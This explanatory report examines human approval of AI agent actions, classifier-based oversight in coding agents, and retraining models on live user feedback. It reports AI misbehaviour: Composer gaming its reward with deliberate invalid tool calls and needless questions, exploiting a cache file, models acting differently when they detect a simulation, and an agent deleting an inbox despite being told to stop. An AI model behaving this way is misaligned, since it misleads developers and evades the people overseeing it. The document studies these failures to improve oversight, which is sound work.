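Requiring a person to approve every large refund helps only if that person notices the wrong ones. The largest experiment so far suggests that people clicking through an agent's requests usually miss such mistakes. Paid testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while a classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. In three other studies, people caught 39% to 66% of the problems, but they saw far more bad work than an agent normally produces. Developers are already handing most routine approvals to classifiers.

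### From a proposed action to a resumed run

A language model can't pay a refund by itself. It writes a tool call as text, and ordinary software carries the call out. An approval prompt sits between those two events. When the refund agent reaches call 8, the sequence looks like this:

1. The model writes the call, with the order number, the amount and the card.
2. The software compares the call with its permission rules. Looking up an order might go straight through, but refunds need approval.
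3. The run pauses, and the supervisor sees the proposed refund.
4. The supervisor approves it, rejects it or, in some systems, changes the amount. The software records the decision.
5. After an approval, the software makes the payment and passes the result to the model. After a rejection, it passes back the refusal and any comment, and the model chooses another step.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how the major agent platforms all pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and resume the run only after the person's explicit decision is recorded. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, also had a "watch mode" that required a person's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who changes its parameters.

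### What users do as they gain experience

Coding agents produce the most data on how people use approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude models, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

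Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

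The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns alone. The interruption rate is also a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in some others they had enough help to continue on their own.

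Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

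The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic lists. It covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and the Claude Code data are overwhelmingly about software. Claude itself classified the sessions, and staff found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some of the move to automatic approval may be people changing a default they never liked, and experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

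### How many dangerous commands people catch

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests for a single permission but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. The figure alone can't establish this, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they haven't found a mistake. But a plan comes once, covers the whole task and is written in ordinary language, so it makes sense that people engage with it more than with their fortieth shell command.

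Measuring how often reviewers catch bad actions requires knowing which actions were bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers were told they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about permissions. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier.

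The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would raise the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Presumably they mostly caught the most blatant commands, which the classifier also flagged.

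Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read, in which case the 5% partly reflects a more careless group.

It's hard to say how far this result carries over to real work. The testers worked in a made-up environment and had no stake in the project, so they had less reason to stop at a delete command than a developer who sees the name of their company's production database in it. They might also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic also doesn't report how many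 safe commands the testers rejected. The 13.6% is best read as a measure of how often people read the commands they routinely approve. A motivated reviewer on a familiar project could probably do much better, but a busy one might not. At a catch rate this low, the expected-loss rule would justify human review only for actions as damaging as deleting the shop's database.

Other experiments found higher detection rates. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) collected 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, which is possible by simply blocking every command, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

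In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of that overreach. They may not have thought it was a mistake to let some of the rest through. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

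Threats made up about 34% of the commands in Wauters's game, and overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day, while Anthropic's testers saw only one bad command in a session. People who expect a problem in every third prompt have a good reason to read carefully that the agent's ordinary users lack. The three studies also differ in their participants, tasks and time pressure, so rarity can't explain the whole gap between their results. Still, a study in which nearly every action is fine would better show how well a shop's supervisor would do.

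### Who notices the mistakes

Besides making quick decisions to approve commands, people have to review agents' finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks on screen. The programmers had read in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

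In 34 of the 43 cases where reviewers missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had resolved the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), so a manager who judges reviewers by visible activity could easily reward the wrong ones.

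Reviewers with more skill at the underlying work resolved more of the hidden faults. Self-rated beginners in Python resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. The groups are small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who has used the refund agent every day for a year may know how it usually behaves and still not know the refund policy.

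Dissanayake and colleagues also checked whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that holds up in larger samples, a visible failure makes people more careful for only about one task. More encouragingly, the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and seems worth trying.

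People report reviewing agents' requests with varying care. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but people may not keep it up through a long session, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

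*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when they had a detailed list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, so showing people more of what the agent did isn't an easy fix. A supervisor who gets all ten refund calls in full may overlook an important detail, such as a delivery date that puts a claim outside the policy.

### Classifiers in place of prompts

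If people don't read most approval prompts, a developer can try to show fewer of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that takes over most approvals in Claude Code. Reading files needs no approval. Neither does editing files inside the project, because version control lets the user review those edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

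The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls so that hostile text on a web page never reaches the classifier. A separate probe scans those results for attempts to hijack the agent. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. It reasons at length and decides again only if it flagged the action the first time.

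| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more bad actions through. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to a person.

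The 17% figure matters most for everyday use, but it's imprecise because it's based on 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a customer service manager who tells the refund agent to "sort this out" hasn't approved whatever amount the agent chooses to refund.

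Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. It argues for making the mode the default based on how people behave in practice. According to its August figures, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A classifier that misses one overreaching action in six is a clear improvement over skipping the checks.

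Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

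This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to sessions that the safety systems flagged, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions they flagged in each mode. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3 and 7.2 per 10,000, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Outside testers have attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it.

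By November 12, 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Cursor has a similar mode, with a classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user even once. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

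In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts showed no sign of reviewing them more carefully. For one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for participants to review. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, a slightly smaller share than the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, so the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts would help over a working day.

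### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that tedious prompts are only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Agents add to this problem because users have to pursue their own goal, approve actions and follow a long, fast-moving record of the agent's work at the same time. Experts who stop doing a task lose skill, and beginners may never learn it well enough to judge the agent. Developers mostly measure speed and completed tasks, so they have little reason to design for the reviewer.

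Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers still notice them, much as Anthropic's experiment did. The shop could add one fake refund with a wrong amount to the supervisor's queue each week and track how often the supervisor catches it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

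Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It cites as evidence that experienced users individually approve fewer actions and interrupt the agent more often.

The data support part of each position. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits the claim that repeated approvals wear people down, but a session is too short for anyone to lose a professional skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting damage mainly on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early findings such as an essay-writing study that recorded brain activity. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill helps people catch faults, so losing it would matter. Yet frequent users of agents did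 no worse in their study, which tested 36 people at one point in time and so can't show the effects of years of delegation. Finding out would require following the same reviewers for months.

Anthropic's position also has a gap, because a person can only intervene after noticing a problem. The programmers who missed hidden faults could read and change every line of the code, and most were confident it was fine. Intervening also takes time. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An approval prompt holds an action back until someone answers, but an instruction in a chat only adds text for the model to read.

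The choice between checking an action beforehand and stepping in afterwards depends on whether the action can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API are irreversible, and for most of the rest, stepping in afterwards is good enough. The irreversible share depends heavily on the job. The refund agent's payments and emails would still need a check beforehand, using a classifier or a limit on the amount to select which ones the supervisor reads.

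Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene, override or reverse them. This list doesn't include approving every action, and a prompt that people click through without reading would be a poor way to meet the requirements. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like this barely address whether a person can realistically do all of it at each decision.

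### Asking for small decisions before the run

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people may be more useful before the agent starts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) presents a way to get detailed guidance from people who couldn't write a specification or check the finished product. The system splits a task into a tree of smaller topics and asks the user simple questions about each, mostly multiple-choice or ranking questions. Users can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the system summarises what it has learned and revises the remaining questions.

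For the refund agent, the system might ask the shop's owner whether a customer with a cracked jug should get the delivery charge back always, never, or only when the whole order is faulty. If the owner picks "never", the system can drop its questions about how to calculate the charge.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents for 37 websites. They derived a detailed list of requirements from each real site to represent what the user wanted, then started each test with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The score is the share of these hidden requirements that the finished document meets. One language model simulated the non-expert user, and another did the scoring.

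| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline gain of 54% compares the last two columns for Gemini, where free-form conversation did worse than asking no questions. The gain over the coding agent that asked no questions was 39% with GPT-5, 19% with Gemini and under 4% with Claude. Finished websites also scored higher when built from the method's documents (0.656) than when built without any questions (0.338).

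This supports Mitchell and colleagues' view that developers should design around what people can judge, and Anthropic's view that people can guide an agent without approving each step. But a simulated user doesn't tire, even after sixty questions, and has definite preferences. The real people in Yan's study often avoided deciding in advance. One group could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all overreach. Concrete questions may work better because deciding what an assistant may ever spend is much harder than deciding who pays for the delivery of one broken blender.

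## Turning users' reactions into new model weights

People who avoid setting rules in advance still react once they see an agent's work. They keep its code or delete it, complain, explain what they wanted, or buy something. A few companies turn these reactions into rewards and use them to retrain their models, in one case as often as every five hours. Most measured gains are modest. The main difficulty is that reactions rarely measure exactly what the developer wants to improve.

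### What each reaction measures

| Signal | What it measures | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | How the user felt about an answer | Only people who bother to click count, and people tend to like answers that flatter them |
| Accepting a suggestion | Whether it looked useful at a glance | The user may not have read it properly |
| Keeping or reverting an edit | Whether the edit was worth keeping | A flawed edit may stay because fixing it is more work, and a good one may go because the plan changed |
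| Complaint in the next message | Dissatisfaction strong enough to mention | Some unhappy users just leave, and others complain about things the agent can't control |
| Correction in words | What the user wanted instead | It may be a new request, or a taste that other users don't share |
| Purchase | Whether the user found something worth the price | Price and delivery times matter too, and people rarely buy what the agent didn't show them |

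Even a fairly good signal can mislead. Suppose users keep 90% of an agent's good edits and 70% of its bad ones. If 80% of the edits are good, users keep 86% overall. If 85% are good, they keep 87%, so a five-point gain in quality raises that figure by only one point. Users would also keep 87% if the share of good edits stayed at 80% but faults became harder to spot, so that they kept 75% of the bad edits.

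The software that records reactions can also introduce errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source system that learns from programmers' reactions to code suggestions. If a programmer doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds, the system records a rejection, even if the programmer accepts the suggestion after checking it for 15 seconds. Knox and Stone's TAMER, by contrast, did not learn from the absence of feedback.

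### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab makes one suggestion at a time, so it isn't an agent, but it gets a lot of reactions. It runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day.

A code-completion tool should sometimes show nothing, because bad suggestions are distracting and the programmer's next step can be impossible to predict. One solution is a filter separate from the model. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot's filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the model itself to withhold suggestions.

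In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15 if it has a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 if it has a 10% chance, so the model should show the suggestion in the first case and nothing in the second. To move the threshold to another value t, a developer would give a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

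The model never has to state p. It varies its output, and training makes the outputs that earned more reward more likely. The direction of each update comes from the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)).

Here π is the probability the model gives to an action, and the average is over actions the current model takes, so the formula needs data from the current model (on-policy data). Suppose last week's version showed a certain kind of suggestion 80% of the time, programmers mostly rejected it, and training has since cut its frequency to 10%. Last week's records contain the suggestion eight times as often as the new model would show it, so training on them keeps penalizing a suggestion the model has mostly stopped making. They also contain few reactions to the suggestions the new model makes instead.

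A developer can reweight old records by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is one eighth here. For agents, the ratios multiply across steps, so the weights can quickly become very large. If the new version is 10% more likely to take each step of a 50-step run, the run gets a weight of about 117, and a few such runs would dominate the update. Cursor addresses this by working quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next update.

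Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, rejected suggestions fell by about 28%. This is the largest gain Cursor has reported from users' live reactions.

RLinf's attempt to reproduce the method is less informative because the team didn't have enough real users and used a language model to judge the suggestions. Each request gets one suggestion and one reaction, which leaves no group of attempts for GRPO to compare, so RLinf used a simplified version of PPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family at 6.5. The experiment shows that the training works, but not whether programmers would have accepted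 more of the suggestions.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor now uses a similar method on Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that simulated training environments copy a programmer's computer quite well but can't copy the programmer. Real use provides both. One cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
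2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
5. The new version runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse at something.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and the cycle starts again.

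The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Bai and colleagues updated their chat model about once a week, using feedback from paid crowdworkers. In this cycle, the feedback comes from customers at work, most of whom aren't trying to rate anything. Their reactions are noisy even when the data are fresh, so each update needs a large batch.

Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates, but if users had been sending a dissatisfied message after 10% of requests, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean one fewer such message in about 320 requests. The two quality measures are also probably close to the rewards the model trained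 on, so they would be expected to improve. An independent check, such as counting bugs found a month later, would be more convincing.

Few companies could measure an effect this small. At a complaint rate of 10%, detecting that fall by the usual statistical standards takes about 142,000 requests for each version. The blender shop, with 1,000 complaints a day, would need more than nine months to compare two versions of its refund agent, and by then the better version would probably be out of date.

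### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Composer found two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first exploited a data-cleaning step in Cursor's training code, which discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call earns nothing because it never reaches the training data. Each update makes real attempts at such tasks less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so broken calls become relatively more common. The model could learn to exploit this gap because its own output determined what the training skipped. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

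The second gap concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. Under Tab's reward values, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.05 on average, so doing nothing is better. Tab is meant to hold back in that case, but a user who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it to make the fix.

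Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking, however often Composer did it. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, though it hasn't published the new formula. One option is a small penalty for needless questions, like the one Trinh and colleagues used when training a model to ask about missing information.

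Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, which alerts developers to each hack.

This is partly right. A user whose request ends in a broken tool call will almost certainly notice that nothing happened. But an objection helps only if it affects the reward or reaches a person at the company, and the training code had discarded the cases with broken tool calls. Cursor found the second problem by monitoring the edit rate, and many users may have seen the model's questions as a sign of care. Developers can also monitor simulations, as Cursor did when it caught Composer 2.5 using a leftover cache file to rebuild a deleted function. Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward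 captures what users want. That is true by definition, but both hacks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

Users are also poor at reporting faults they can't see. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved only 39% of hidden faults, even with the code in front of them. Live users are therefore most useful against cheating that leaves the work visibly unfinished.

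A better argument for live training is that models sometimes recognise a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano describes models that detect they are in a fake environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real work removes that difference, but any bad habit, harmless in a simulation, then affects customers until somebody notices it.

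### Learning from purchases and the next message

A reward is a single number, but users often explain what was wrong. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use both rewards and explanations in LOFA, a system described in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on records from Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com.

LOFA first learns from purchases. For each of about 7,000 conversations that ended in a sale, the model ranks the available products. The reward depends on where it ranks the product the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth, and 0 if the product is missing from the list. A reply in the wrong format gets −1.

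The second stage uses the customer's next message. A language model sorts these messages into five types:

- The customer points out that the agent ignored a stated requirement.
- The customer adds a requirement that the agent could have worked out from context.
- The customer rejects the suggestions without giving a reason.
- The customer reveals a preference by comparing products.
- The customer changes the subject or gives up.

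The team discards the last type because it provides little information about the recommendation. Of the remaining 8,249 examples, about two thirds are requirements the agent could have inferred, and a quarter are rejections without a reason.

The training resembles Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5, with the customer's message in place of the hint. A copy of the model sees the conversation, the customer's next message and an explanation of what probably went wrong. Training then moves the word probabilities of the agent, which sees only the conversation, towards the copy's. If a customer writes "I meant a jug for the small blender", the agent can learn which words in its earlier reply should have been different, a level of detail that a purchase can't provide.

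| Training | Bought product ranked first | Reply judged to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Next messages only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then next messages | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mostly improved the ranking, and messages mostly improved the replies. But Zhang and colleagues tested everything on old records, so the results don't show whether live customers would buy more or be happier. The purchase data also exclude everyone who left without buying.

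The last column depends on a language model's judgement, and in one of the team's own examples that judge may have accepted a false promise. A customer wants an outfit that can arrive today, and the deployed agent lists sets that will arrive tomorrow. The LOFA-trained model's reply promises fast delivery, and the judge marks the problem as solved. But two of the three brands it recommends were also in the deployed agent's list, with delivery tomorrow. The products may be different, but the model may also have learned to promise faster delivery than the shop can provide.

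### Deciding how far a correction should apply

A correction from one customer may be wrong for the next. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent, "You left out the delivery charge. Could you use bullet points? And do you sell toasters?" The first sentence should probably change how the agent handles all similar refunds. The second is a personal preference, and the third has nothing to do with the refund.

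*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a system that separates these parts before training. SLIFT labels a user's point a "Fix" if every fully correct answer to the original request would have to meet it, and a "Spec" if only some correct answers would. Anything that gives no reliable direction for improvement is a "Null". In the example, the delivery charge is a Fix, the bullet points are a Spec and the toasters are a Null.

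SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. The first is trained on the Fixes and writes the answer. The second is trained on the Specs and processes that answer, then either leaves it alone or generates a request for a specific change. SLIFT doesn't use Nulls as training targets.

On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. A method that learned from each message as a whole reached only 49.6. SLIFT's training also needed examples of when to leave an answer alone. Without them, another model, Ministral3-14B, scored 57.6% on an instruction-following test, compared with 69.7% with the full system and 65.9% before any training.

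Real feedback was much less useful than simulated feedback. A language model judged the feedback relevant, specific and actionable on 97% of tasks with simulated users and 50% with real users. Matching the two sets by task type barely changed the gap. Nulls made up about 26% of the points in the simulated feedback and 38% in the real feedback. After training on real conversations, Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on instruction following, but by only about one point when a reward model compared its answers with the original answers in conversations from the same source. Results from simulated users are therefore likely to overstate what a company can learn from its customers. SLIFT's tests also used single answers in chat, where a correction usually refers to something the user has just read, while an agent's user may be complaining about a tool call from an hour ago.

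### Asking support staff instead of customers

Customers don't owe anyone a clear explanation, but employees can provide one as part of their job. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, tested this at Airbnb with 40 human support staff and more than 5,000 live cases. For each customer message, a language model searched the company's documents and suggested two replies. The employee then did four things:

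1. chose the better reply and marked how much better it was
2. recorded whether they would use it, and why
3. marked which of the retrieved documents were relevant
4. added any information that the model had missed

A reviewer and a language model then checked these labels against what the employee had actually sent. This catches mistakes that ordinary labelling can't, such as when an employee marks reply A as better but sends reply B. Labels from live work passed these checks more often than Airbnb's earlier labels, which people had made from old records. Agreement rose from 64% to 83% for choosing the better reply. It rose from 44% to 92% for document relevance, probably because someone solving the case knows which documents helped.

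| Measure | Before | Trained on labels from old records | Trained on labels from live cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The gains that Zhao and colleagues highlight (11.7%, 14.8% and 8.4% on the first three rows) compare the first and last columns. Training on labels from old records had already produced between 50% and 70% of each gain. The test cases also came from the live system, which favours the model trained on live labels. Speed is the more certain benefit, because retraining time fell from three months to weeks. Staff also used the model's suggestions 4.5% more often.

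The pilot also shows why it helps to record which replies people use as well as which they prefer. Training on strong preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but the score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only replies that staff had used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Employees are responsible for the replies they send to customers, so they may check them more carefully than replies they only rate.

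The median times for the four labelling steps add up to almost six minutes per case, so labelling about 11 cases a day took each employee about an hour. Zhao and colleagues report that these employees were as productive as those who didn't label anything, but warn of fatigue over longer periods. Staff could do most of the labelling after the case without a loss of quality, except for missing information, where agreement was 76.5% if they noted it immediately and 63.9% if they waited.

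### When a run lasts for hours

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and get user feedback only every few hours. They argue that this feedback will be clearer because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Rarer feedback makes each update slower. Suppose an update needs 100,000 reactions, and a product collects that many in five hours when each run takes 15 minutes. If each run takes five hours instead and the product does the same total amount of work, it collects 5,000 reactions every five hours, so it needs about four days to collect enough for an update.

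Long runs also make it harder to keep the data on-policy. If Cursor releases a new version every five hours, a six-hour run ends after a newer version has replaced the one that started it. Cursor can update less often or correct for the difference between versions, but the correction becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows.

A judgement on a finished result is not always clear either. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the company's current model takes an average of 110 steps per task on CursorBench at extra high effort. One verdict on 110 steps does not solve the credit assignment problem, and a user who returns after several hours has much more to check than one looking at a single edit.

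Cursor's recent models train on long tasks, though not necessarily on live ones. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* lists trillions of tokens of Cursor data in the model's training data, including real interactions between developers and agents. For Grok 4.7, the company weighted reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. Neither model's announcement mentions whether the five-hour loop is still running.

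For long runs, a correction in words is probably more useful than a rating. A thumbs down on the blender refund applies to all ten calls, but "you used last year's refund policy" points to call 4.

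## Storing corrections in memory and instructions

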